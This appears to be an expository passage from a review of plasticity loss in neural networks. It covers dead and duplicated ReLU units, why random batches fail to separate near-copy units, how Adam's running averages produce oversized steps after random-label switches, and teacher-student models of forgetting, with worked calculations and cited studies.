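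The units in these examples still get gradients at the switch, but those gradients only push them towards outputting zero. Once a unit is dead, the frozen-unit theorem of Joudaki and colleagues applies, and gradient descent no longer changes its incoming weights. The theorem covers any set of dead units in a feedforward network. All networks with the same incoming weights for those units form a flat subspace of weight space, and neither full-batch nor random-batch gradient descent leaves it. Because the subspace is flat, a finite step along it stays within it, whereas a finite step along a curved surface could leave the surface.

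The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the units stay silent. A silent unit can become active again if the inputs that reach it change.

A unit that is active on only a few inputs still learns, but slowly. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) found that when a single unit is close to its solution, the error in most directions of its weight space is multiplied by about 1 − ηp at each step, where η is the learning rate and p is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. A unit active on 5 percent of inputs therefore needs about ten times as many steps as one active on 50 percent. Raising the learning rate generally doesn't help, because the remaining directions limit how large a step can be.

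### How a dead unit can revive

A unit with w = 1, b = −2 and inputs x between 0 and 1 is dead, because its weighted sum, x − 2, is at most −1. If a new task has inputs between 0 and 3, the unit becomes active for x above 2 without any change to its weights. The table compares this change in inputs with changes to the unit itself or to the layer before it.

| Change | Weighted sum | Active for x in [0, 1] | Active for x in [0, 3] |
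|---|---|---|---|
| None | x − 2 | never | above 2 |
| Halve w and b | 0.5x − 1 | never | above 2 |
| Halve w only | 0.5x − 2 | never | never |
| Halve b only | x − 1 | never | above 1 |
| Reverse the signs of w and b | 2 − x | always | below 2 |
| Earlier layer triples its output | 3x − 2 | above ⅔ | above ⅔ |

Decaying w and b at the same rate keeps the unit's threshold at x = −b/w = 2, however long the decay continues. If only w decays, the threshold rises and the unit becomes harder to revive. Reversing the signs of both w and b revives the unit immediately. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) proposes doing this to whole layers at initialization if too many data points produce no activity.

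New inputs give the unit a gradient, but the errors determine whether its threshold rises or falls. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 3] and the learning rate is 0.01. If the new target is x, the unit's output is too low wherever it is active, so one step lowers its threshold from 2 to about 1.92. If the target is zero, one step raises the threshold to about 2.02, moving the unit back towards inactivity.

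How often inactive units revive in practice is less clear. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, states that ReLU units often go inactive but rarely stay so for the whole of training, and illustrates this with a toy model. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, counted inactive units in an image classifier and found that many died early in training and very few recovered. Stronger weight decay increased the number of dead units. They suggest this is because weight decay keeps weighted sums close to zero, where a small step can make a unit inactive. Their measurements are better evidence than the survey's statement, but they come from training on a single fixed task, where the inputs to the network never change.

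Even on a fixed task, earlier layers can change what a unit receives. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) makes this point about language models, where every ReLU layer follows other trainable parts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this more directly in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe another network's internal activity with a small number of active units, called features. Features that ReLU had silenced revived slowly during ordinary training but stayed dead permanently when the bias was frozen. Other features were silent only because the design keeps just the most active ones on each input. These revived almost as well with the bias frozen, because the more active features were still learning to be less active.

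An orthogonality penalty gives a dead unit another source of movement. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* adds a term to the loss that pushes the units in a layer towards incoming weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. For two units with two inputs, the penalty is

(|w₁|² − 1)² + (|w₂|² − 1)² + 2(w₁·w₂)²

The last term links the units, so w₂ can move whenever w₁ does, even if unit 2 gets no gradient from the task. Suppose the units have no biases, both inputs are always positive, w₁ = (0, 1) and w₂ = (−1, 0). Unit 2 is dead, and the penalty is zero. If training on the new task changes w₁ to (0.6, 0.8), the penalty's gradient on w₂ is (−1.44, −1.92), and a step of 0.1 moves w₂ to about (−0.86, 0.19). Unit 2 now responds to the input (0.1, 0.9). But if training changes w₁ to (−0.6, 0.8), w₂ moves to about (−0.86, −0.19), and unit 2 still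 outputs zero for all positive inputs.

The researchers therefore describe revival as plausible but not guaranteed. In their experiments, networks trained with the penalty accumulated far fewer dormant units, which could partly reflect fewer deaths. In some cases the number fell during training, which means that more units revived than died. The penalty's effect is limited because it does not act on biases. A unit with incoming weights of length 1 and a bias of −2 cannot respond to any input vector shorter than 2, whatever direction its weights point. For the unit in the table, the penalty is already zero.

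Normalisation layers can also link dead units to active ones, because they compute each unit's signal from sums over the whole layer. Random noise applied to every weight can change a dead unit's weights without this link. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with noise alone, far fewer units died if the noise reached every weight than if it came from random batches, which leave the weights of dead units unchanged.

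A reset is the most direct remedy because it replaces the weights that keep the unit inactive. If the unit in the table gets a bias of zero and a random w that is equally likely to be positive or negative, it has a one-in-two chance of becoming active on its old inputs, and if it doesn't, it can be reset again. A program must also decide when a unit has been inactive for too long, and Farias and Jozefiak's practical rule compares each inactive period with that unit's own past activity. Joudaki and colleagues tested a related method in a run of 5 million examples with a changing target. Halfway through, they switched on a training rule that keeps resetting little-used units, and the loss, which had been rising under ordinary gradient descent, began to fall.

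## Two units that have become near copies

A network with no dead units can still lose capacity, because some of its units may compute the same thing. If we replace the ReLU unit with x = 2, w = 0.5 and a = 3 with two units that each have w = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the output is still 3. When the target changes to 1, the error is 2, so each incoming weight gets a gradient of 2 · 1.5 · 1 · 2 = 6 and each outgoing weight a gradient of 2. Both units take the same step and remain identical. A target of −1,000 would make the steps much larger, but they would still be the same for both units.

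The two units receive the same gradient for any loss and any new task, because they share the error term and have the same pathway terms. The pair can only ever compute what one unit with a doubled outgoing weight could compute.

For two units to stay identical, their outgoing weights have to match too. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a unit is split into copies with the same incoming weights, each copy's incoming gradient is proportional to its share of the outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight of 3 is divided into 2.7 and 0.3, the incoming gradients are 10.8 and 1.2, so the units differ after one step.

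Joudaki and colleagues prove a general version for networks of any depth. It applies when the units can be divided into groups whose members have the same activation function and no connections to each other. For any two connected groups, every unit in the second must also receive the same total weight from the first, and every unit in the first must send the same total weight to the second. Then all units in a group have the same activity on every input, and all weights between two groups get the same gradient. Gradient descent keeps these totals equal on any batch of any data, so the units in each group remain copies.

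Two units can be copies even if their individual incoming weights differ, as long as the weights from each group of copies add up to the same total. Suppose units 1 and 2 are copies with activity h. Their weights into unit 3 are 0.7 and 0.3, and their weights into unit 4 are 0.3 and 0.7. Units 3 and 4 both receive an input of h, so they are also copies if their outgoing weights are equal. All four incoming weights then change by the same amount at each step, so the totals stay equal.

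The result also covers momentum and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's steps using running averages of its past gradients, as long as those averages start equal for the copies. Ordinary weight decay can't separate two units with equal weights, because it shrinks both by the same proportion, although Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay as a possible exception.

### Copies made on purpose

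To test the theorem, Joudaki and colleagues trained networks for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then doubled each network's width by copying its units and trained it for another 500 passes on the same task. To see how alike the copies remained, they measured the share of variation in the units' activity that was explained by the average of each group of copies. With plain gradient descent on random batches, the copies in fully connected networks stayed alike and the extra width went unused. Training with Adam followed a different path but did not separate the copies either.

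Small disturbances did get these networks out of the cloned state. In runs where the researchers added random noise to the gradients, a single step with noise about 1 percent of the gradient's size was enough to start separating the copies. Dropout, which silences randomly chosen units at each step, also worked, because it often silences one copy and leaves the other active. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, left the cloned state after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

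Engineers run into the same problem when they enlarge a partly trained language model by copying its units. In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) doubled the width of some layers halfway through a training run of 200 billion tokens (pieces of text). The copies got identical gradients under both optimisers they analysed, AdamW and Muon. The model recovered faster and reached a lower final loss when they reset the optimiser's running averages for the new copies alone than when they reset them for both copies and originals, or gave the copies the same averages as the originals. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes another remedy, adding a little random noise to the new weights.

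In *Scaling Smart*, Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) report that copied weights in their language models drifted apart in most layers without any such help. They tentatively attribute the drift to sources of randomness such as dropout. If they are right, the finding is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem does not cover dropout.

Copies that form during training are rarely exact. When Joudaki and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 40 image tasks in a row, the share of dead or duplicate units rose as training accuracy fell. They counted two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activities exceeded 0.95, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees between them. The theorem does not cover such a pair, because the two units' gradients differ slightly.

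### Near copies under the averaged gradient

If training could use the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, near copies would often cause only a delay. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied two ReLU units learning the sum of two target units whose weights are at most 90 degrees apart. Starting from small weights, both units first turn towards the direction halfway between the targets and become near copies, which brings them close to a saddle like the one at zero in the two-weight network. Li and colleagues prove that for typical starting weights, the units then separate under gradient flow and reach the solution.

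Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, show that training on random batches can behave very differently. Their network has two ReLU units without biases, and its inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2. Its output is

a₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂·x)

The target of the first task is max(0, x₁), where x₁ is the first coordinate of the input, so one unit would be enough to learn it. The target of the second task is |x|, the distance of the input from the centre of the disc. The simulations use a weight decay strength of λ = 1/20 for both tasks.

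On the second task, two units that point in the same direction act as a single unit. Their risk, which is half the squared error averaged over all inputs, cannot fall below 1 − 4/π² (about 0.595). Two units pointing in opposite directions cover the whole disc and reach a risk of about 0.194. Zhao and colleagues count a run as successful when its risk falls to 0.4, because the risk can fall that far only if the units have separated.

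The first task shrinks the angle δ between the two units. Weight decay shrinks every part of their incoming weights, but the task restores only the part along x₁, so the part perpendicular to x₁ decays. After a first task of length T, δ is roughly proportional to exp(−λT). Without weight decay, it would shrink only like 1/T.

On the second task, the averaged gradient pushes the units apart. While the angle is small, it grows at the rate 2/π − λ, or about 0.587. The delay before the network recovers is therefore

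λT / (2/π − λ) ≈ 0.085 · T

plus an amount that stays bounded as T grows. In one simulation with T = 400, averaged training took 34.4 units of time to reach a risk of 0.4.

### Why random batches miss the signal

A ReLU unit without a bias is active on the half of the disc that its incoming weights point towards. If the incoming weights of two units are a small angle δ apart, the units are both active or both inactive everywhere except in two thin wedges, which together make up a fraction δ/π of the disc.

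When both units are active, the error pushes their incoming weights in the same direction, and when both are inactive, neither gets a gradient. If their outgoing weights are equal, the gradient does not change the difference between their incoming weights in either case, while weight decay steadily shrinks it.

When an input falls in a wedge, only one unit is active, so only that unit gets a gradient. The network's output there is close to zero and the target is |x|, so the error is large. The resulting update turns the active unit towards the input and away from the other unit. With batch size b and step size η, one such input turns the unit by about 2η/b on average.

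A batch contains bδ/π wedge inputs on average, so the average turn is 2ηδ/π per step, or 2δ/π per unit of time. Weight decay subtracts λδ, so the averaged growth rate is (2/π − λ) · δ. The averaged gradient produces this small turn continuously, but a random batch produces either a turn of about 2η/b or none.

At δ = 0.001, about one input in 3,142 falls in a wedge. With b = 16 and η = 0.001, training uses 16,000 inputs per unit of time. About five of them fall in a wedge and separate the units, so the units soon stop being near copies.

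After a first task with T = 400, exp(−λT) is exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the angle were that small, one input in 1.5 billion would fall in a wedge. The angle in the simulation was larger, 1.67 × 10⁻⁸, because the exponential is multiplied by a constant that depends on the starting weights. At that angle, only one input in 188 million separates the units. If the angle stayed the same, the expected wait would be about 12,000 units of time, compared with the 34 that averaged training takes.

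The angle does not stay the same, because weight decay continues to shrink it until a wedge input arrives. The expected number of wedge inputs per step starts at bδ/π and falls at the rate λ, so over an unlimited run it adds up to only

bδ / (πλη)

Zhao and colleagues call bδ/η the disagreement budget. If each wedge input led to recovery, the chance of recovering would be 1 − exp(−budget/(πλ)). The table gives this estimate for b = 16, η = 0.001 and λ = 1/20.

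| Angle δ at the switch | Inputs in a wedge | Budget bδ/η | Expected wedge inputs over the whole run | Estimated chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 3,142 | 16 | 102 | nearly 100% |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 314,000 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 1.67 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 188 million | 0.00027 | 0.0017 | 0.17% |

One wedge input is usually enough for recovery. It raises the angle to about 2η/b, which brings the budget to about 2 regardless of batch size and step size. At this weight decay, the expected number of further wedge inputs is then about 13. In simulations that started from constructed pairs of near copies, every recovery followed a wedge input, and 81 to 100 percent of the runs that had one recovered, depending on the setting.

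Multiplying the target by 100 would make each of these turns larger, but it would not make wedge inputs more common, because their share depends only on the angle. A strong average signal can therefore be of little use to a network learning from random batches if the examples that carry it almost never appear in them.

Learning can stall because the two units' gradients are too similar to separate them, even if no term of either gradient is small. Here the error is large and both units get ordinary gradients. Each unit is active on half of all inputs, so a count of inactive units would not reveal the problem. The network at first lowers the risk from about 0.63 to 0.60 by adjusting the scale of its output.

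### How long the failure lasts

Zhao and colleagues took 64 sets of starting weights and trained each network on the first task for different lengths of time. They then trained it on the second task for 200 units of time, using either random batches of 16 or the averaged gradient. The step size was 0.001.

| Length of first task | Recovered with random batches | Recovered with averaged gradient |
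|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 59 | 64 |
| 300 | 20 | 64 |
| 400 | 7 | 64 |

At T = 400, the seven networks that recovered had started with units pointing in nearly opposite directions. Training on the first task had shrunk one unit almost to zero, so its direction had barely changed. None of the other 57 networks received any wedge inputs.

Their theorem concerns small step sizes. Once the first task is longer than a constant times ln(b/η), a fresh network very probably learns the second task within a fixed time, while the previously trained one fails for a time of order exp(c/η), where c is a positive constant. They do not calculate c, so the theorem does not give the length of the failure at a particular step size. The guarantee is limited in time because random fluctuations could eventually move the pair's shared output scale far from its usual value,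 after which the proof no longer applies.

Longer training does not make up for small batches within this period. In five simulated settings, some runs recovered in the first 112 units of time, but none recovered between then and the end at 450. With an angle of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.01, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 raised the recovery rate from 8 to 94 percent. The batch size needed for a fixed chance of recovery grows at least in proportion to η · exp(λT), so each extra 14 units of first-task training at least doubles it.

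Smaller steps also help, because the network trains on more inputs before the angle shrinks. For any fixed first task, Zhao and colleagues prove that small enough steps make recovery very probable within a bounded time. The failure therefore requires a first task that is long relative to the step size. But reducing the step size η from 0.004 to 0.00025 means 16 times as many steps, and it only raised the first-task length at which half the networks failed from 242 to 295.

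Even very weak noise can separate the pair if it differs between the units. Zhao and colleagues started from an angle of 0.00001 and added random noise this weak to the weights after each step. The share of runs that recovered by time 1,000 rose from 4 to 89 percent when each unit received independent noise, but only to 5 percent when both received the same noise. The randomness of the batches helps little for the same reason, since both units see the same examples and usually respond to them in the same way.

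Weight decay often protects plasticity in larger networks, as in Farias and Jozefiak's experiments, but here it brings the two units together during the first task and keeps them together during the second. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off for the second task, runs continued to recover until the simulation ended. They suggest that pulling the weights towards their initial values, instead of towards zero, would move the units apart.

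The proof applies to a limited set of starting weights, which random initialisation produces about 1 percent of the time. In that set, both outgoing weights are positive and the units start on opposite sides of the first task's direction. The network also has the minimum width needed for the second task. As with the single ReLU unit, a wider network may learn the new target through other units. Smooth activation functions have no sharp boundary between active and inactive, so every input can affect the two units slightly differently. Zhao and colleagues do not establish how quickly random batches would separate such a pair.

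## Images given new random labels: the surge of gradient after the switch

New random labels produce a large error that moves the units strongly, and the damage comes from how far and in which direction they move. Units that are nearly identical stay that way because the error moves them alike.

As in the test of deep linear networks, the researchers train a network to memorise random labels for a fixed set of images, then redraw the labels and continue training from the current weights. A picture of a 3 might have the label 7 in one task and 2 in the next. Since the labels follow no pattern, the network has to learn them image by image, and each new set is about as hard as the last. A difference in difficulty therefore would not explain why a trained network does worse on a later set than a fresh one would.

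Gradients surge after the images get new random labels. They would stay tiny if networks failed at this test because they were stuck at an old optimum.

### The error term before and after the switch

With ten possible labels, the network outputs ten scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Differentiating it gives a separate error term for each score:

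error = probability of that label − (1 if the label is correct, 0 if not)

Suppose the network has memorised the labels and assigns each correct one a probability of 0.999, with the rest split evenly among the others. The loss is then 0.001, and no error is larger than 0.001. After the redraw, about nine images in ten have a different label. On each of them, the error is 0.999 for the old label and almost −1 for the new one, and the loss is 9.1. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten labels has a loss of only 2.3, so the trained network starts the new task with a much higher loss than a fresh one.

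After the switch, the error term is about a thousand times larger and the pathway terms are unchanged, so the gradients were small before the switch only because the errors were small.

### How Adam turns the jump into oversized steps

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient g and a running average v of its square:

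m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

change in the weight = −α · m / (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also scales them up, by less and less as training continues.

If the gradient g is constant, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the weight moves by α at every step, however small g is. A small gradient therefore need not slow Adam down, unless it is so small that ε matters or it keeps changing sign.

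With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand. After a sudden jump, m catches up within a few dozen steps while v still consists largely of the old, small gradients, so Adam divides a large number by one that is too small. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, calculate the effect for a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes k times as large. With ε = 0, the size of the nth step after the jump, in multiples of the learning rate, is

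(β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)) / √(β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ))

For very large k, the first step is 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate. The steps keep growing until the twelfth, which is 6.6 times the learning rate.

| Gradient after the jump | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 times as large | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
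| Very many times | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Once the gradient has jumped a hundredfold, a larger jump barely changes the size of Adam's step. A fresh network also has large gradients, but Adam's bias correction keeps its first step at exactly α.

Over the first 12 steps, a weight in the bottom row moves by 68 learning rates instead of 12. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.068. A unit in the first layer has 784 incoming weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the pixel values of a typical image add up to about 100. If all the weights fall by 0.068, the unit's weighted sum therefore falls by about 7. Under a standard initialisation, these sums mostly lie between −1 and 1, so a dozen steps in the same direction are more than enough to make such a unit inactive on every image.

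### Most of the ReLU units die

Lyle and colleagues (2023) observed this in a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, which memorised random labels for 5,000 MNIST images. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, the usual decay rates and an ε of 10⁻⁹. After they redrew the labels, training soon diverged. Most of the units died, and accuracy fell to a trivial level on a task that a fresh network could learn perfectly.

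Reducing β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 and adding 0.001 to v before taking the square root prevented the collapse. The added constant has much the same effect as a larger ε. With both decay rates at 0.9, m averages the gradients and v averages their squares using the same weights. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so no step can exceed the learning rate. The added constant keeps the denominator above 0.03, so a constant gradient of 0.0001 moves its weight by only 0.003 learning rates per step instead of a full learning rate, and the denominator is already large when the gradient jumps. Both changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

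In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on how closely Adam can follow a moving optimum. One term, which comes from fluctuations in v, shrinks with the fourth power of ε, but a larger ε also makes the steps smaller and can slow adaptation. In their simulations, plain gradient descent on random batches followed a fast-moving target better than Adam, while Adam did better when noise was the main problem. The simulated targets drift a little at every step, so they are only a loose guide to a complete redraw of labels. In direct comparisons on image tasks, *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) likewise reports less loss of plasticity with plain gradient descent than with Adam across five problems, including random MNIST labels.

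The jumps are this large partly because, in this test, the network memorises each set of labels almost perfectly before the switch. Ellis and colleagues measured the gradients of an agent learning a survival game. The agent's training objective changes each time it collects new data. With Adam, the gradient rose by only about 29 percent after each change and then fell below its earlier average. Even if the rise had lasted, the steps would have been at most about 1.3 times the learning rate, according to the top row of the table.

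Ellis and colleagues restart the step counter in Adam's early correction at each change but keep m and v. This limits the steps after a large jump in the gradient and makes them smaller than usual after a slight one. On ten Atari games, it raised the human-normalised score of one kind of agent from 28.8 to 65.7 percent. Clearing m and v as well lowered the score to 23.5 percent, so the old averages were evidently still useful to these agents. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites reinforcement-learning studies in which bringing the two decay rates closer together reduced instability, but equal rates did not help the agents Ellis and colleagues tested.

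### Erasing the old labels, then fitting the new ones

Lyle and colleagues (2024) tracked a small network step by step after changing the MNIST labels it had memorised. For roughly the first hundred steps, the network mainly unlearns. Its scores shrink and its probabilities become more even, while the number of dead units rises sharply. The network then fits the new labels, its predictions become confident again, and some of the dead units recover.

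A network can make a wrong answer less confident by shrinking either the weights from the hidden units to the scores or the activity of the hidden units. Shrinking the weights would leave the units' slopes intact, but the networks mostly shrank the activity.

The outgoing weights explain why this pushes a unit the same way on all images. A hidden unit with activity h adds a·h to each score, with a different outgoing weight a for each of the ten labels. The gradient with respect to h on one image is the sum of the ten errors, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. The new label is random, so on average the errors are about 0.9 for the old label and −0.1 for each of the others. The sum is therefore about

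(outgoing weight to the old label) − (mean of all ten outgoing weights)

A unit that helped produce the memorised answers has a positive difference on most images where it is active, so training lowers its activity there. The gradient of each incoming weight is this difference times the input. Pixel values and the outputs of earlier ReLU units are never negative, so if the difference is positive on all of these images, no incoming weight has a negative gradient. Training then lowers the weights or leaves them unchanged, and the unit's weighted sum falls on every image that shares any nonzero inputs with these, including images where the unit was already inactive. Those inactive images contribute nothing to the gradient, so they cannot raise the weighted sum again.

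Lyle and colleagues found this pattern in many units, whose early updates lowered the weighted sum on every image. In other units, the updates raised it on every image, as expected from the same reasoning for units whose outgoing weights opposed the old labels. Such a unit can become active on all images. It then still passes gradients on, but it acts as a linear function, so a linear layer could compute anything it adds. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the number of these linearised units also spiked right after a switch, and this happened with several activation functions.

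Adam's oversized steps make the push more likely to kill units. In a network with one hidden layer, clearing Adam's averages at the switch roughly halved the number of dead units. Some units still died, which shows that the shared direction of the push can kill units even without outdated averages.

As the probabilities even out, each image's error becomes about −0.9 for its own new label and about 0.1 for each of the others. Since the new labels are unrelated to the old ones, different images push the same unit in different directions, and the units can begin to distinguish the images again. This recovery is only partial and depends on enough units having survived the first phase.

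### Sudden and gradual changes

Lyle and colleagues tested whether a bigger shift is better at restarting learning. They trained convolutional networks on random CIFAR-10 labels and redrew between 1 and 100 percent of the labels at each switch. Smaller redraws came more often, so every network got the same total number of new labels, equivalent to 40 complete redraws spaced 100,000 steps apart.

Redrawing 1 percent at a time barely affected performance, while redrawing 10 percent led to a much faster decline. The researchers used ReLU, leaky ReLU and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The leaky network's units cannot die, but it still declined in much the same way, though slightly more smoothly, so a sudden switch does damage not only by silencing ReLU units.

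A network that keeps 99 percent of its labels has an easier task at any one moment, which may explain some of the gap. But it still has to replace all its labels many times during the run, so it cannot have lost much of its ability to memorise.

Adam's arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference between small and large redraws. In the example with a memorised probability of 0.999, redrawing 1 percent of the labels makes the average error about ten times as large. According to the table, a tenfold jump lasting 12 steps would still produce updates of five times the learning rate. The other 99 percent of the labels probably protect the network. If an update lowers a unit on every image, it creates errors on images whose labels have not changed, and the gradients from those images push the unit back up. After a complete redraw, only about a tenth of the images keep their old label, so far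 fewer images produce gradients that oppose the update.

In their February 2026 study, Liu and Mou changed all the labels together in steps instead of switching a few at a time. They moved each image's target from the old label to an even spread over all ten labels, and then to the new label. With 50 equal steps, the first step lowers the old label's target probability from 1 to 0.964, so the error starts at about 0.04 instead of almost 1. With two steps, the network trains first on the even targets and then on the new labels, and the error starts at about 0.9 each time.

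Liu and Mou trained a network with four layers of 256 ReLU units to learn labels for 5,120 MNIST images. With abrupt switches, its training accuracy fell from 100 percent to chance within 50 tasks. Spreading each switch over two steps reduced the decline but did not prevent it, while 50 steps kept accuracy close to perfect. Using more steps also left fewer dormant units, which they define as units active on at most 1 percent of test inputs. The protection was incomplete, as they also report a slight loss of plasticity after the 35th task.

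The experiments are stronger evidence for this result than their theorem, which assumes that each small change of task amounts to a slight linear transformation of the weights. Under that assumption, the new loss at one set of weights equals the old loss at a nearby set, so a good solution to the new task always exists close to the old one. Arbitrary new labels need not satisfy this assumption.

Lyle and colleagues found that fully connected networks with layer normalisation and a small amount of weight decay still reached nearly 100 percent accuracy after all the labels had been redrawn 200 times. Liu and Mou also used layer normalisation, but their network lost accuracy just as quickly with weight decay as without it. They used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the 0.00001 that Lyle and colleagues used for their fully connected networks. This difference may explain the conflicting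 results, since smaller steps give gradients from different images more time to correct a unit before it dies, but neither group tested this.

### Whether a large switch revives units

The surge of gradient does not revive a unit that is already dead. New labels leave the images unchanged, so a dead unit in the first layer receives the same inputs as before.

With Adam, a unit that has just died may move further from recovery. Its gradient is zero, but m is not, so its weights keep moving in the direction that made it inactive. If the unit dies after the twelfth step of a very large jump in the gradient, each weight moves by about another 59 times the learning rate as m decays.

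The units that recover while the network fits the new labels must therefore have recovered in some other way. Some may have stayed active on a few images that the count missed. Others, in later layers, may have revived as the layers before them changed. Revival was rare in the single-task training that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues studied, where over 99 percent of the units that died under Adam stayed dead. Under plain gradient descent with momentum, about 75 percent of the units that died were still dead at the end. Most revivals under that method followed a cut in the learning rate, and most of the revived units soon died again.

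Changing the images as well as the labels gives dead units a better chance of becoming active again. Nakatsuka and Kubo counted dead units in a small convolutional network over 500 tasks made from ImageNet photographs. In the second layer, no units were dead after the first task, 9.4 percent were dead after the 50th, and none were dead after the 500th. But in the last hidden layer, the share rose from 24 to 35 and then to 90 percent, and late in the sequence the network's accuracy was 28 points below a fresh network's. At a tenth of the learning rate, 49 percent of the last hidden layer was dead after the 500th task, and the network's accuracy was 4 points above a fresh network's.

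The results with random labels therefore give little support to the idea that a large shift reactivates units. The surge of gradient first deactivates many units that were still active. Units that are inactive only because their weights are small still have nonzero slopes, and a sufficiently different task can put them to use.

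## A second teacher: when a network reuses active units and when it recruits inactive ones

After the task changes, training can recruit inactive units or modify those already active. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) studied when each happens in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*.

The researchers trained a small network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network, called the teacher, and then switched to a second teacher. They could set the similarity of the two tasks exactly because the teachers supplied the targets.

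In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, which is enough to match both teachers. Each input x consists of D independent numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The student's output is

h₁ · g(w₁·x/√D) + h₂ · g(w₂·x/√D)

where g is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The incoming weights w₁ and w₂ carry over to the second task, but the student gets new, small random output weights h₁ and h₂. The researchers keep the old output weights so that they can still measure the error on the first task. Forgetting is the rise in that error after the switch.

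The similarity V is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' incoming weight vectors. At V = 0 the vectors are at right angles, and at V = 1 they are identical.

By the end of the first task, one student unit was almost perfectly aligned with the first teacher and the other was nearly inactive. Both units start small and grow in response to the same error, so if one grows faster and removes the error, the other stops growing.

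### Why the idle unit can learn

Write zₖ for the weighted sum wₖ·x/√D. The gradients have the same form as before:

gradient of wₖ = e · hₖ · g′(zₖ) · x/√D

gradient of hₖ = e · g(zₖ)

The idle unit's weighted sum is close to zero, where g is steepest, so its slope is about 0.80, while the active unit's slope averages about 0.56. The idle unit's new output weight h₂ is small, typically about 0.03, but it isn't zero, so w₂ can start changing immediately. The output weight itself barely changes at first because the unit's activity is also small.

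The new output weights also make the student's output close to zero at the switch, so its error is nearly as large as the target. The student doesn't start the second task with confident wrong predictions, which may be why the switch doesn't make its units inactive, whereas new random labels can.

How much of this error reaches the idle unit depends on the active one. The active unit's activity is large, so h₁ can grow quickly if that activity is correlated with the new target. At V = 0 the two are uncorrelated, so the active unit must change direction to reduce the error. At V = 1 it can remove all the error.

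Lee and colleagues follow these changes with equations for the alignment of each student unit with each teacher. For the new teacher, whose incoming weights are w‡, the alignment of unit k is uₖ = wₖ·w‡/D, and it changes at the rate

rate of uₖ = −α · hₖ · (average of e · g′(zₖ) · y)

where α is the learning rate and y is the teacher's own weighted sum. One unit of time is D training examples.

The equations become simpler if h₁ reaches its best value before the active unit turns. Let m be the length of w‡ − h₁w₁, divided by √D. This measures how much of the new teacher's direction is still missing, and it is very close to √(1 − V²). Let p be the size of the idle unit's incoming weights along the missing direction. With a learning rate of 1 and a teacher output weight of 1, the idle unit starts to grow at the rates

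rate of p = 0.45 · m · h₂

rate of h₂ = 0.45 · m · p

These are the equations of the two-weight network near zero, with a signal of 0.45·m, so the idle unit's weights grow exponentially. Meanwhile, the active unit turns towards the new teacher at the rate

h₁ · √(1 − V²) · 2/(π√(4 − V²))

The table shows values calculated from these formulas. Its last column gives the error on the first task if the active unit turned all the way to the second teacher. On the same scale, a network that always outputs zero has an error of 0.17.

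| Similarity V | Best h₁ | Squared error left over | Missing part m | Turning rate of active unit | First-task error after full reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 77% | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 46% | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 21% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the teachers are at right angles, turning the active unit would do the most damage to the first task, but the unit gets almost no gradient because it has no output weight on the new task. If the teachers are identical, the unit already points in the right direction. At intermediate angles, the unit has both a sizeable output weight and a direction to correct, so it turns and the network forgets the first task.

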